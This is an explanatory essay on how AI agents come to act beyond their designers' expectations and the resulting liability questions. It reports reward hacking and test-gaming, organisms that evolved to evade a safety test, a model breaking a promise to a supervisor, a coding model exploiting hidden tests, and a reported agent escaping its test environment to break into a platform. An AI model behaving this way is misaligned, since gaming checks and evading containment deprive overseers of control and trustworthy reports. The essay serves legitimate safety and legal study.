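# Unexpected behaviour of artificial agents as a legal and safety risk

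## What does it mean for an agent to act beyond its designers' expectations?

An artificial agent is a software system or robot that pursues a goal by choosing and taking actions with little human direction. Many modern agents get their behaviour from training rather than from line-by-line programming, and they sometimes do things their designers did not intend or expect. This behaviour can be valuable, but it can also do harm. That creates a safety problem of how to guard against behaviour nobody anticipated, and a legal problem of who is responsible for damage nobody foresaw.

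Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, illustrated the legal problem with a hypothetical case in a 2018 column for Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine. A manufacturer sells a driverless hybrid car. Its designers give the software the goal of greater fuel efficiency and let it experiment with how the car runs, within the rules of the road and what passengers expect. About a month after release, the software in one car finds that the car runs more efficiently overall if it starts the day with a full battery. So it runs the petrol engine overnight in the garage, and carbon monoxide kills everyone in the household. In court, the designers say they had considered crashes and empty tanks but had never imagined this.

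Calo is not very worried about driverless cars that crash, since courts have adapted to stranger technologies. He thinks a much harder case is his hypothetical hybrid car that learns to run its engine in the garage overnight to charge its battery, and kills the household with carbon monoxide. Whether he is right depends on what the designers mean when they say they did not foresee this.

### Four ideas that come apart

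Behaviour is *unintended* when the designers did not aim for it. It is *unauthorised* when it exceeds what someone with the right to set limits has allowed. It is *unexpected* when the designers did not anticipate it, whether or not they could have. A harm is *unforeseeable* when a reasonable person in the defendant's position could not have anticipated it. Unlike the other three terms, this one depends on a court's later judgement of what a person in that position should have been able to anticipate, and what the defendant actually anticipated does not settle the question.

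An agent's behaviour can be unintended, unauthorised or surprising, and each can occur without the other two. A company that puts a million driverless cars on the road does not want any crashes, but it expects some, the driving is lawful, and any court would call the crashes foreseeable. In an example from *Liability for Autonomous Agent Design* (Heckman and Wobbrock, 1999), a programmer writes an agent to collect cash-machine PINs from a bank's network. The agent does what the programmer wanted and expected, but without the bank's permission. *Robotics and the Lessons of Cyberlaw* (Calo, 2015) mentions a bot by the artist Darius Kazemi that buys random items on Amazon. Kazemi cannot tell what it will buy next, but he meant the purchases to be random and authorised the shopping, and anyone could foresee that some purchases would be odd.

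Unforeseeability is harder to isolate, because a harm that no reasonable person could anticipate will nearly always be unintended and unexpected too. Even so, a harm can be called legally unforeseeable when the defendant knew of the danger, as a case that Calo relies on shows. In 1954 the Washington Supreme Court held that a company was not liable for blasting that had frightened mother mink on a nearby farm into killing their young. Calo explains the result by saying that this kind of harm was not foreseeable. But the farmer had told the company about his mink, and the blasting continued for a time, according to a study summary, Past Paper Hero's *Foster v. Preston Mill Co*. The trial judge had awarded him $1,953.68 because of that warning, according to the appeal opinion by Hamley (1954), in *Foster v. Preston Mill Co*, but the higher court reversed the award. Strictly, the judges were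 deciding how far a blaster's liability without fault extends, so "unforeseeable" is a loose description of their ruling.

The four terms apply unevenly to Calo's car. The deaths were unintended, and Calo stipulates that they were unexpected. Whether they were unauthorised is arguable, because no instruction mentioned running the engine in the garage, but the software was supposed to respect passengers' expectations, which would rule out poisoning them. Lawyers would fight over whether the deaths were foreseeable. "We did not expect it" describes the designers' state of mind, and designers who never ask what might go wrong can say it sincerely about almost any outcome.

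### Agents, rewards and the welcome kind of surprise

Heckman and Wobbrock adopt the computer scientist Pattie Maes's definition of an autonomous agent: a computational system that senses and acts on its own in a complex, changing environment, and so carries out the goals its designers set. Ordinary software of the 1990s did nothing until a person pressed a key or clicked a mouse, whereas an agent keeps working on a task while the user is elsewhere. Calo similarly requires a robot to sense the world, process what it senses and act on the result. A laptop with a camera senses and processes but does not act on the world, and a remote-control car acts but leaves the processing to its operator. Calo treats all three abilities as matters of degree, and he would count some software without a body as a robot, such as a program that can order a takeaway on a line of credit.

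The Law Commission, which reviews the law of England and Wales, gives a more everyday example in its discussion paper *AI and the Law* (2025). A customer tells an agent to plan and book a holiday. The agent itself breaks this goal into steps (a destination, flights, a hotel, a budget) and carries them out through a web browser, perhaps agreeing on the room price with the hotel's own agent.

In older, rule-based systems, a programmer supplied the rules, and the same input gave the same output. In training by reward, which engineers call reinforcement learning, the programmer supplies a way of scoring actions instead. The system tries an action and receives a score, and the training procedure adjusts the system's internal numbers to make high-scoring actions more likely. This cycle often repeats a very large number of times. The designers control the score but do not specify the actions, and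 training does nothing to protect anything the score leaves out. The score for Calo's car included fuel economy but not the air in the house. Training by reward also makes reward hacking possible, in which a system earns a high score in a way its designers did not intend.

Unexpected behaviour also produces results that designers welcome. In 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol at the board game Go. It had first learned from games between human experts and then played hundreds of thousands of games against itself, while training reinforced the strongest winning strategies. In the second game against Lee, professional commentators at first took its move 37 for a mistake. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's head, recalls in *From games to biology and beyond* (2026) that about a hundred moves later the stone was exactly where AlphaGo needed it to win. Google DeepMind puts the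 chance of such a move at 1 in 10,000. According to an exhibit on Google Arts & Culture, this was AlphaGo's own estimate of how likely a player was to choose the move, so it measures how far the move departed from human habit, not how good it was.

Designers have practical reasons to want more unexpected behaviour. Calo writes that setting a goal and training a system is quicker than writing code for every behaviour, that a system that learns from what it has done keeps improving, and that it may reach solutions no human would have found. Gillette reportedly got a patentable improvement to the toothbrush from a program known as a "Creativity Machine". Hassabis gives the more recent example of AlphaEvolve, a coding agent that found a new way to multiply matrices, an operation central to nearly all modern neural networks. Calo therefore advises designers against trying to eliminate such behaviour.

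Move 37 and the car's behaviour that night in the garage could come from the same sort of process, but the settings differ. In Go, only winning matters, the score measures it completely, and a bad move can at worst lose a game. The car's score measured a small part of what its owners cared about, and its experiments could affect things outside the car.

### Emergence, and Balkin's reply

Calo calls this capacity *emergence*, which he defines in the 2015 article as "unpredictably useful behavior". He prefers the term to the more usual "autonomy", which suggests that the machine is somehow deciding to act. He thinks little is gained by pretending that robots have anything like intent. He borrows the idea from the writer Steven Johnson, who describes emergence as the movement from simple low-level rules to sophisticated results. In the standard example, each ant follows a few simple rules, and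 the colony completes complicated work that no ant has planned.

In Calo's view, three "essential qualities" set robotics apart from the internet: emergence, embodiment (the capacity to do physical harm) and social valence (people's tendency to treat robots as something like living things). The combination of emergence with embodiment worries him most. Criminal courts look for a guilty state of mind, contract law requires agreement between the parties, and tort (the law of civil wrongs) considers what the defendant could foresee. Calo claims that all of these are missing when someone deliberately builds a system to be unpredictable. His definition of emergence fits this argument a little awkwardly, since it mentions only useful behaviour and the legal problems start with harmful behaviour. The concept is easier to use if it covers any behaviour, useful or not, that no one programmed and that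 arises from learning, from the setting or from interaction with other systems.

In *The Path of Robotics Law*, the Yale constitutional lawyer Jack Balkin (2015) agrees that "emergence" is the better word but disagrees about the source of the problem. He argues that technologies have no essential qualities for lawyers to respond to, because what seems essential changes as people find new uses for them. Thirty years earlier, he points out, people would have said that the essence of a mobile phone was making calls away from home. In his view, unpredictable machines trouble lawyers because existing legal doctrine has no easy way to assign responsibility for what they do. If it did, emergence would not strike lawyers as especially distinctive, however much it interested engineers or philosophers.

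Balkin also explains the unpredictability more broadly. Calo attributes it mostly to complex algorithms, including those that learn from experience, and Balkin adds the way people build and maintain software. One company makes the hardware, another the operating system, and others the applications and plug-ins, while updates arrive over the internet without the owner noticing. The combination produces bugs. Lawrence Lessig's well-known internet law slogan, "code is law", means that software can govern what people do. Balkin's converse, "Code is lawless", means that self-learning systems may be unpredictable and may not follow human ideas of proper conduct. He also doesn't think physical injury deserves its special place, since trading programs can wreck a securities market without physically hurting anyone.

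Calo and Balkin disagree less than the rhetoric suggests. Calo knows that code has many authors and interacts with other code, and two of his examples, a book listed for millions of dollars and the sudden stock-market plunge of 2010, involve programs reacting to one another and no physical harm. But Balkin's account of the sources of surprise has aged better. The Law Commission describes a typical supply chain in which one company trains a general model, another adapts it with data collected by a third, and a hospital uses the result. A bad outcome may surprise each of them for a different reason, and some of those reasons will be better excuses than others.

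Balkin also predicts that people will be opportunistic, playing emergence down when a system produces something they can own or sell and playing it up when the system does damage. Heckman and Wobbrock had already called this second move the "but my agent did it" defence in 1999, and reported that such defences had not succeeded. If Balkin is right, a defendant's statement that some behaviour was emergent should start an inquiry into who could have known what, rather than end it.

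### Negligence, strict liability and foreseeability

Negligence is liability for harm caused by carelessness. Under the general principles of American law that Heckman and Wobbrock set out, the injured person has to prove that the designer failed to take reasonable care, that this failure caused the harm, and that the harm falls within the range for which the designer is legally responsible. The designer may still have a defence, for instance that the victim knew of the danger and accepted it. Good intentions do not help, because the standard is what a prudent person would have done in the same circumstances. That standard rises as technology improves. A common way to apply it is to weigh the likelihood and severity of an injury against the burden of preventing it. For Calo's car, that means weighing the chance of killing a family against the burden of adding a rule that stops the car from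 running its engine in a closed garage.

Under strict liability, neither fault nor intent matters, according to CALI's open casebook *Introduction to Strict Liability*. The claimant must show that the defendant acted and that the action caused harm. Courts and legislators reserve the rule for activities they consider especially dangerous, and blasting is the classic example. In the United States and elsewhere, a version of it also covers makers and sellers of defective products, partly because a manufacturer can insure against losses, or absorb them, more easily than a customer can. Discussing the garage, Calo claims that even under strict liability the victim must show that the defendant could have foreseen at least the category of harm.

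To be liable, a defendant must have been able to foresee the nature of the injury, but not its extent. Heckman and Wobbrock imagine a faulty agent that makes a sleeping laptop beep loudly. The designer probably could not have foreseen the noise setting off an avalanche in the Swiss Alps, but she probably could have foreseen it making someone drop the laptop. The Law Commission imagines a household robot designed to recognise and avoid people, which harms no one in a very large number of tests. After release, one of these robots injures an infant while cleaning. Nobody can find out why, though perhaps it mistook the child for rubbish. The Commission, which says that with AI "unexpected outcomes are expected", thinks the makers will have difficulty arguing that the injury was unforeseeable. Even a very small risk can be foreseeable, and the exact mechanism need not be, so the relevant risk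 is simply that a robot sharing a floor with an infant might hurt the infant.

That reasoning makes the garage a weak example for Calo's point. Most drivers know that running an engine in a closed garage is dangerous, even if the accident sounds unforeseeable when described as software that discovers a benefit in overnight charging and poisons a household. Engineers who let experimental software control a petrol engine could fairly be expected to consider where the exhaust would go. The designers in Calo's example seem to have failed to check for a known danger, though his general point still holds because a harm of a truly new kind could defeat a claim.

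A negligence claim can still fail even if the harm was foreseeable. If the robot's makers took every reasonable precaution, they were not careless, and the injured child's family may recover nothing from them in negligence.

### Two risks

The safety risk is harm that no protective measure addresses, because engineers design safeguards against hazards they have thought of. The makers in Calo's story had prepared for collisions and stranded passengers, but neither preparation protected anyone from gas. The risk is no longer hypothetical. Penningtons Manches Cooper's *AI liability enters the real world* recounts OpenAI's disclosure in July 2026 that an agent had escaped a controlled test environment and broken into the AI platform Hugging Face without direct human instruction.

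The legal risk is that an AI system causes harm for which no person or company is liable. Calo writes of "victims without perpetrators", and the Law Commission of "liability gaps". The Commission regards such gaps as possible but not certain, and adds that they need not be unjust, since plenty of ordinary harm also goes uncompensated. Others doubt that such gaps will often arise. In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an expert group that publishes statements on how English law applies to new technology, concluded that existing law can resolve most disputes over AI harm. Matthew Lavy, who led the drafting, argued in remarks reported by the Law Gazette that in practice a user has decided to deploy the AI, and that in most real examples this decision is the cause of the harm.

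The Taskforce's statement is not law, and it leaves room for the plea that Calo's designers make. Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified* reports the Taskforce's finding that developers of general-purpose models will not usually be liable for unforeseeable harms further down the chain. This connects the safety risk to the legal one, because a developer builds no safeguard against a hazard it never thought of, and can later use the same oversight to argue that nobody could have foreseen the harm.

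## How does unexpected behaviour arise?

Unexpected behaviour can arise in at least four ways. Training can settle on a high-scoring solution that the designers did not want. A system can learn a goal that matches the intended one in training but differs from it in other situations. Training on a narrow task can change how a model behaves on unrelated tasks. Programs that each work as intended can produce an absurd result when they interact. These differences matter for the designer's excuse as well as for the engineering. A designer who could have spotted the problem by watching the system run for a minute has a weaker excuse than one who could not have found it with any test known at the time.

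### High scores by the wrong route

In 2016 OpenAI trained an agent to play CoastRunners, a boat racing game. Most players try to finish quickly and ahead of the other boats, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress round the course. OpenAI assumed that a high score would go with finishing the race. *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (OpenAI, 2016) reports that the trained agent steered into an isolated lagoon and turned in a large circle, knocking over the same three targets each time they reappeared. Although it caught fire, rammed other boats and went the wrong way round the track, it scored on average 20% more than human players.

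Circling can earn more points than finishing the course. Suppose, using invented numbers, that each target is worth 10 points and a boat that completes the course hits 40 of them, earning 400 points before its race ends. One circuit of the lagoon earns 30 points, so a circling boat has 390 points after 13 circuits and 420 after 14. If there is time for a fourteenth circuit, circling scores higher than finishing. Crossing the line earns no points in itself and ends the supply of targets, so a training procedure that strengthens whatever scores well will strengthen circling.

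Engineers call points of this kind shaping rewards, which reward steps towards a goal to make the goal easier to learn. As DeepMind (2020) explained, shaping rewards can change which behaviour is best unless they are "potential-based". A potential-based reward gives points for progress on some measure, such as distance to the finish, and deducts them when the boat loses ground. Ignoring any discount for delay, a boat that travels in a full circle then earns a total of zero. The CoastRunners targets gave points on every pass and deducted none.

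The mismatch between the score and the race was therefore in the game's rules before training began. OpenAI thought that a very small amount of human feedback might have prevented the circling, which is plausible, since anyone who watched the boat could see that it was not racing. The episode is a better example of a reasonable-looking assumption that nobody checked than of a limit on foresight.

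*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018) collects first-hand accounts of unexpected behaviour that researchers in digital evolution had been sharing for years. In this field, a computer generates many variants of a design, keeps the ones that score best, varies those and repeats. In one account, Karl Sims wanted virtual creatures to evolve ways of walking and scored them on their speed over the ground. Evolution produced tall, rigid bodies that gained speed by falling over. In another, a system for repairing software had to fix a faulty sorting program and was scored on how few items in the output were out of order. It produced a program that returned an empty list, which scored well because it contained no items to be out of order.

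Charles Ofria's case is more troubling, because the unexpected behaviour arose from a safeguard. Ofria wanted to stop his digital organisms from evolving to copy themselves faster. Whenever a mutation occurred, he measured the mutant's copying rate in a separate test environment and deleted the mutant if it copied faster than its parent. The rates held steady for a while and then began to climb, because the test environment always supplied the same inputs and organisms had evolved to stop copying themselves when they received them. Ofria then randomised the inputs to match the normal environment. Organisms evolved that only sometimes performed the tasks that sped up their copying, so some of them passed the test by luck. The organisms didn't need to understand anything, because the test removed those that copied quickly in it and left those that copied slowly there.

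Reward hacking has since spread from games and simulations to language models that write code, where automated tests often determine the score. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) describes how METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, examined OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before release. The model packed exploits into its intermediate submissions to reveal information about a hidden set of tests. METR detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had run with the same supporting software. After ten years of such cases, developers have good reason to expect reward hacking, though a particular hack may still surprise them.

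### The right score and the wrong goal

The boat's score was a bad measure of what OpenAI wanted. But a system can learn the wrong goal even when its score is exactly right. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation. In a new situation, the system keeps its skills but uses them to pursue something its designers did not intend.

The standard demonstration uses CoinRun, a simple video game in which the player starts at the left of a level, dodges enemies and obstacles, and collects a coin. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes an agent trained on levels where the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. When researchers moved the coin to random places, the agent generally ignored it and ran on to the end of the level. This differs from an ordinary failure of ability, in which the agent dies or gets stuck, because the agent still crossed the level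 competently.

The designers used a scoring rule, *R*, that gives the agent 1 point when it first touches the coin. A different rule, *R′*, would give 1 point when the agent first reaches the right-hand end. On every training level the two rules award their points together, so the scores contain no information about which rule the agent is learning to satisfy, and more practice on the same levels doesn't help. *CoinRun* (2023) describes an agent trained on 100,000 levels for 200 million time steps. When the coin's position was randomised, this agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. An agent can easily pick up a coin that happens to lie on its route. The trained agent's extra 3.63 percentage points could come simply from better avoidance of monsters and lava, and it did run straight past coins.

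A small change to training can correct this error. In the 2021 experiments, the error became rarer the more often the coin appeared in random places during training. In a replication reported in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), varying the coin's position within the last fifth of the level was enough to train an agent that went for coins anywhere.

The fix is easy, however, only for someone who has noticed that the coin never moves. CoinRun has a handful of features, and a careful designer could list the ones that always accompany success. Nobody can do that for a system trained on a large part of the internet, where countless things go together by accident. The excuse that the training data gave no sign of trouble is therefore weak for the designer of a small game but stronger for the developer of a general model. This difference may shrink somewhat. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation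 in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained agents on more than 100 different sequences of tasks and observed them in more than 250 unfamiliar environments. They found that salient features, the ones that stand out, drive what an agent goes on to pursue. If that holds for larger systems, developers would at least know which coincidences to break up first.

### Narrow training, broad change

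In early 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues reported that training a model to behave badly on one narrow task can affect its behaviour in unrelated areas, an effect they named emergent misalignment. They further trained GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's main models, on 6,000 short exchanges. In each, a user asked for help with some code and the assistant supplied code with a security flaw, without mentioning it. The examples contained nothing about ethics, politics or the future of humanity.

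The researchers then asked the model open questions unrelated to programming. It sometimes answered that AI should enslave humans, or gave harmful advice to people asking for help with ordinary problems. On a selected set of eight questions, about 20% of its answers were misaligned in this sense, while the original GPT-4o gave no such answers. The rate depended heavily on the question, and the effect was weaker in some other models.

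Training on secure code did not produce this result, so further training on code was not enough to cause it. When the user had asked for the flawed code, for instance to teach a class on computer security, training on it did not produce the result either, so the code alone was not the cause. A natural reading is that the original training strengthened something more general than bad coding, such as a readiness to harm a person who trusts the assistant, and that this also affected answers on other subjects.

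Later work has connected the effect to reward hacking. Højmark and colleagues cite experiments from 2025 in which training on overt hacks also increased misaligned behaviour on dissimilar tasks. A model that learns to exploit a flawed coding test may therefore also misbehave outside coding tests. One remedy, inoculation prompting, works much like the computer security class example: developers reword the training instructions to permit the hack, so that using it no longer conflicts with them. This reduces the problem, but the model can still generalise in undesirable ways.

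In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) asked why narrow training makes a model's answers to some questions much more misaligned than others. They tried different learning schedules to see whether a model could learn the narrow task equally well while staying better behaved in general, but found no strong example. They could predict, to some extent, how misaligned an answer would be after the narrow training from the original model's activations, the internal numbers it computes while reading the question. The training also shifted the activations for the training examples and the unrelated questions in overlapping ways, which fits the idea that it strengthens something general.

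Good behaviour seems to spread too. OpenAI reports that training models on beneficial behaviour in some domains improved their behaviour in others, and that the gains persisted under adversarial pressure.

Whether a developer has an excuse depends heavily on the date. A developer who trained a model on flawed code in 2024 and got a model that favoured tyranny could fairly say that nobody knew this could happen. By the end of 2026, the effect has a name and a body of research, and Zhang and colleagues' result suggests that a developer could identify some of the riskier questions before training starts.

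### Two pricing programs and a book about flies

Learning is not necessary for any of this. The two programs behind Calo's example of the multimillion-dollar book probably did little more than multiply.

In April 2011, a researcher in Michael Eisen's laboratory at Berkeley looked on Amazon for a copy of Peter Lawrence's *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print classic of developmental biology. *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies* (Eisen, 2011) reports that there were 15 used copies from $35.54 and two new ones, priced at $1,730,045.91 and $2,198,177.95. Eisen tracked the prices and worked out the rule behind each. Once a day, a seller called profnath set its price at 0.9983 times that of its rival, bordeebook. Later, bordeebook set its own price at 1.270589 times profnath's.

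Both rules make some commercial sense. The lower multiplier always made profnath the cheapest seller by a small margin. Eisen's guess about the higher multiplier was that bordeebook did not own a copy. Because it had a better reputation with customers, it could list the book at a higher price and, if anyone ordered, buy profnath's copy and resell it at a profit.

Write *p* for bordeebook's price at the start of a round. In one round profnath moves to 0.9983*p*, and bordeebook then moves to

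1.270589 × 0.9983 × *p* ≈ 1.2684*p*.

The price therefore grows by almost 27% a round. From $2,198,177.95 it goes to about $2.79 million after one round and $3.54 million after two. The peak was $23,698,655.93, which is 10.781 times the starting price, so the number of rounds is

ln(10.781) ÷ ln(1.2684) ≈ 10.0.

January Magazine's *The 23 Million Dollar Book* (2011) dates Eisen's observations from 8 to 18 April, which is consistent with ten rounds at one a day. If the loop had started at $35.54, the price of the cheapest used copy, it would have needed about 56 rounds, or eight weeks, to reach the peak. The Scholarly Kitchen (2011) reported that the loop ended when profnath noticed. Eisen saw profnath's price fall to $106.23, and bordeebook's followed to $134.97, again 1.27 times as much.

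The price rises without limit whenever the product of the two multipliers is above 1. Given profnath's 0.9983, any markup by bordeebook of more than about 0.17% is enough. Neither seller could have predicted this alone, because each knew only its own multiplier, and testing either program against a fixed competitor would have shown nothing wrong. But a seller didn't need to predict the spiral to stop it. A maximum price of, say, $1,000 would have taken one line of code and contained any upward spiral, whatever its cause.

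### How training spreads a trait

A hack or bad habit that appears once in training may disappear or become part of how the model works in general. Some of the most recent research examines which of these happens, and much of it concerns *reward-seeking*. A model can learn a single reward hack, such as skipping the hard tests, as a narrow reflex, whereas reward-seeking is a general tendency. Højmark and colleagues, who work at OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, call a model reward-seeking to the degree that its behaviour depends on what it believes is rewarded by its grader, the automated process that scores its output. "Belief" here need only mean information that the model has absorbed and that affects what it does.

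Reward-seeking is hard to measure, since a model that follows the grader and a model that follows its developers' intentions behave identically as long as the grader rewards what the developers intended. To pull them apart, the researchers planted false beliefs. They generated thousands of fake memos, articles and transcripts from a world in which, for example, OpenAI's grader prefers double quotation marks in code and OpenAI's leadership prefers single ones. They trained one copy of a model on these documents and a second copy on documents with the preferences swapped. Then they gave both copies the same programming tasks. If *R*₁ is the share of solutions with double quotation marks when the grader supposedly likes them, and *R*₂ the share when the leadership does, the measure is

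gap = ln(*R*₁ ÷ (1 − *R*₁)) − ln(*R*₂ ÷ (1 − *R*₂)).

A positive gap means the model sides with the grader. The logarithms keep the measure informative when a share is close to 0% or 100%.

The documents had to describe two parties with opposing tastes. In early trials they described only one party's taste. A model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that European law favoured a certain style, reasoned that the leadership must endorse European law, and adopted the style. The researchers also tested the finished method on three models they had trained to please a known party. It identified the right party in nearly every comparison. The exception was the model trained to please users, which leaned slightly towards the grader on three of four sets of tasks.

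They then applied the method to four stages of the reinforcement learning run behind OpenAI's o3, in a version without safety training. The gap in favour of the grader, averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, grew from the early stages to the late ones. The corresponding gaps changed comparatively little when the documents set users against the leadership, or either against European law, so the models had not just become more responsive to anyone's preferences. The growth was uneven, though, and the evidence for it was mixed on two of the four main sets of tasks.

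Quotation marks are harmless, so the researchers repeated the exercise with honesty. In this test, the model must promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, then finds that it cannot finish its task without the tool. The table gives the share of runs in which the model broke its promise.

| Stage of training | Documents say the grader rewards finishing the task | Documents say the grader rewards honesty | Gap in log-odds |
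|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

The 87% is close to what the late model did before it had read any of the documents, so the planted belief did not make it dishonest. The 9% is more striking, because the late model kept its word after reading that the grader rewarded honesty, even though it had also read that the leadership preferred a finished task. This kind of honesty may last only as long as the model expects someone to be scoring it.

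The researchers also tested models that Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had trained to hack their rewards. The average shift towards the grader's preferred style rose from 33 to 86 percentage points for OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, and from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5. Training a model to cheat on tests seems to make it follow graders' preferences more in general, though the size of the effect varies widely. The o3 result may not be general either. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 4 December 2026) describes an attempt to reproduce it that found no such effect in Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reward-based training. This was one person's project on a training course, and Olmo was trained differently from o3. It therefore does little to undermine the original measurements, but it is a reason not to assume that all models trained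 by reward change in the same way.

A blog post, *Physics of RL*, offers a toy model of how training could favour reasoning about the reward. The model resembles the replicator equation from evolutionary biology. Suppose a share *p* of a model's attempts at a task involve reasoning about the reward and succeed at a rate *a*, while the rest rely on a trick specific to the task and succeed at a rate *b*. In the basic replicator equation, *p* then changes in proportion to *p*(1 − *p*)(*a* − *b*). If *a* is larger, reasoning about the reward spreads, slowly while it is rare and then faster. When there are many tasks, a trick for one may be useless on the next, but considering what the grader checks for applies to all of them, so practice on each task can strengthen the habit on the others. In the post's simulations, a habit that starts out very rare can take over if the training is varied enough.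 This assumes that reasoning about the reward brings an advantage on average and carries over between tasks at least as well as the specific tricks do. The post warns against taking the details too seriously.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*, published on 3 December 2026 with co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, makes this sort of reasoning more rigorous. Its framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, quantifies the training pressures that make a trait more or less common, and the researchers have tested it on actual training runs. It too predicts that, for the same amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as reward-seeking.

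In CoinRun, moving the coin worked because it created levels in which running to the wall scored badly. Developers can't fix reward-seeking simply by adding more kinds of task, because the grader supplies the score in all of them, and a model that correctly anticipates the grader will score well on every one.

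## Why is it hard to predict or rule out in advance?

Developers who want no surprises from an agent can try to *predict* what it will do or to *bound* it, which means establishing what it cannot do, whatever it tries. For example, a maximum price on the book about flies would have been a bound.

It can be possible to rule out a behaviour without being able to predict what an agent will do. Very few people can predict a chess grandmaster's next move, but anyone who knows the rules can guarantee that a bishop on a light square will never land on a dark one. This guarantee holds however strong the player is, because it comes from the rules. It is also narrow, since a bishop confined to light squares can still deliver checkmate. "Nobody could have predicted this" is therefore an incomplete excuse for an agent's behaviour, because somebody may still have been able to make that behaviour impossible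 easily.

### Predicting the winner but not the moves

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, argues that nobody can precisely and consistently predict the specific actions of a system smarter than any human, even if they know its final goals. He reasons that if a person could accurately predict all of the system's decisions, that person could make the same decisions and would therefore be as smart as the system. But the system is by definition smarter than any person, so nobody can accurately predict all its decisions.

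The proof rests on the doubtful assumption that anyone who can reproduce a decision is as smart as whatever made it. A clerk who worked through a chess program's arithmetic by hand would arrive at its exact move without being any good at chess. But the clerk would take far too long for the answer to be useful, so it is still true in practice that people cannot reliably work out a much stronger player's moves by studying the position. Yampolskiy also acknowledges that the claim doesn't exclude statistical predictions that beat chance, and he notes that the developers of the chess computer Deep Blue could predict that it would try to win, even though they did not know which moves it would make.

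In *Belief in Intelligence*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008) explains how someone can predict the outcome of an agent's actions without predicting the actions themselves. He cannot guess what move Garry Kasparov, the former world chess champion, will play against an ordinary grandmaster. He would guess the same move for either player, whichever looks best to a weak player like himself. Yet he confidently expects the game to end in one of the many positions in which Kasparov has won. Similarly, when a friend drives him to the airport through a city he doesn't know, he can predict that they will arrive without being able to predict a single turn.

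Chess ratings quantify this kind of knowledge. Under the standard Elo formula, a player rated 400 points above an opponent should score about ten points for every one the opponent scores. The formula includes no information about the moves either player will make.

These predictions depend on knowing what the player or driver is trying to do and how good they are at it. With a trained agent, developers often do not know which goal training has produced, which limits how well they can predict outcomes from goals. The CoinRun agent was a competent runner, but anyone who assumed it was trying to reach the coin would have predicted the wrong ending.

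A bound on an agent's behaviour can hold even for actions that nobody predicted, so safety does not necessarily require someone to predict every action. Unpredictability alone therefore does not rule out completely safe AI, although Yampolskiy concludes that it always will. Separate impossibility results address whether developers can establish useful bounds.

### What no checker can do for every program

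Rice's theorem, which the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, concerns questions about what programs do, such as whether a program ever prints the word "fire". If the answer is yes for some programs and no for others, no single procedure can answer the question correctly for every program in a finite time. The theorem does not apply to questions about a program's text, such as how many lines it has.

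Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, explain intuitively why no safety checker can be perfect. If one existed, an opponent could write a program that contains a copy of the checker, runs it on the program's own code and does the opposite of the verdict. The program would misbehave if the checker returned "safe" and behave well if it returned "unsafe", so the checker would be wrong either way.

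In *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016), Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues apply the same kind of reasoning to AI that far surpasses human intelligence. The paper appeared in a journal in 2021 and attracted a lot of press coverage. Their argument starts from the halting problem. Alan Turing and Alonzo Church showed that no general procedure can determine, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop.

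1. Suppose a procedure called Harm could always determine whether a given program, on a given input, will harm humans.
2. Take any program *T* and input *I*. Write a new program that first runs *T* on *I*, sealed off from the world, and then runs a routine that certainly harms humans.
3. The new program reaches the harmful routine only if *T* stops. It therefore harms humans exactly when *T* stops.
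4. Applying Harm to the new program would reveal whether *T* stops. Since this would work for every *T* and *I*, Harm would solve the halting problem, which is impossible. Harm cannot exist.

This result applies to programs in general. To apply it to superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that a superintelligent machine must be able to run any program, on inputs as complex as the state of the world. Checking the machine would then mean checking every program.

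Researchers at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) objected to this step in *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021). They pointed out that engineers never need to check arbitrary programs, only the ones they intend to use. Similarly, no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, but mathematicians can still prove particular ones, such as Pythagoras' theorem. A program that prints one harmless line and stops is entirely predictable. Engineers can also write software to be easier to verify, and they could design even a very capable AI not to run arbitrary programs.

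Alfonseca and colleagues anticipated part of this reply. They accept that formal verification (proving mathematically that software meets a specification) works for restricted programs, such as those that schedule trains. They think a machine restricted in this way could not help with problems like epidemics, poverty and climate change. But they do not show that such problems require a machine able to run every possible program, and CSER's objection seems right on this point.

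One of the examples used by Alfonseca and colleagues now supports CSER's argument. A "busy beaver" is the program of a given size that writes the most symbols before it stops, and no general procedure can identify busy beavers. In 2016 Alfonseca and colleagues noted that nobody had been able to prove that about 40 tiny programs, with only five internal states each, run for ever. In 2024 an online collaboration, the Busy Beaver Challenge, settled all the remaining five-state cases with a computer-checked proof. The general problem remains unsolvable, and these particular cases took decades to solve even though the programs are far simpler than any AI model.

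### Verifying a restricted system

Melo and colleagues propose building AI systems from parts with proven properties, instead of training an arbitrary system and trying to check it afterwards. An ordinary neural network suits this approach because each layer does a fixed amount of arithmetic, so a finite stack of layers always finishes. If the input is *L* bits long, there are 2ᴸ possible inputs, and in principle a developer could try them all. In practice there are far too many to try, since even a message of 125 characters takes about 1,000 bits in ordinary encoding, and 2¹⁰⁰⁰ is roughly a 1 followed by 301 zeros.

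A filter is more practical. A "judge" program checks each output, and if it rejects one, the system sends a harmless stock reply instead. This limits what the system can output without anyone having to predict it. The filter's value depends entirely on the judge, and Melo and colleagues acknowledge that defining a good one is the main difficulty.

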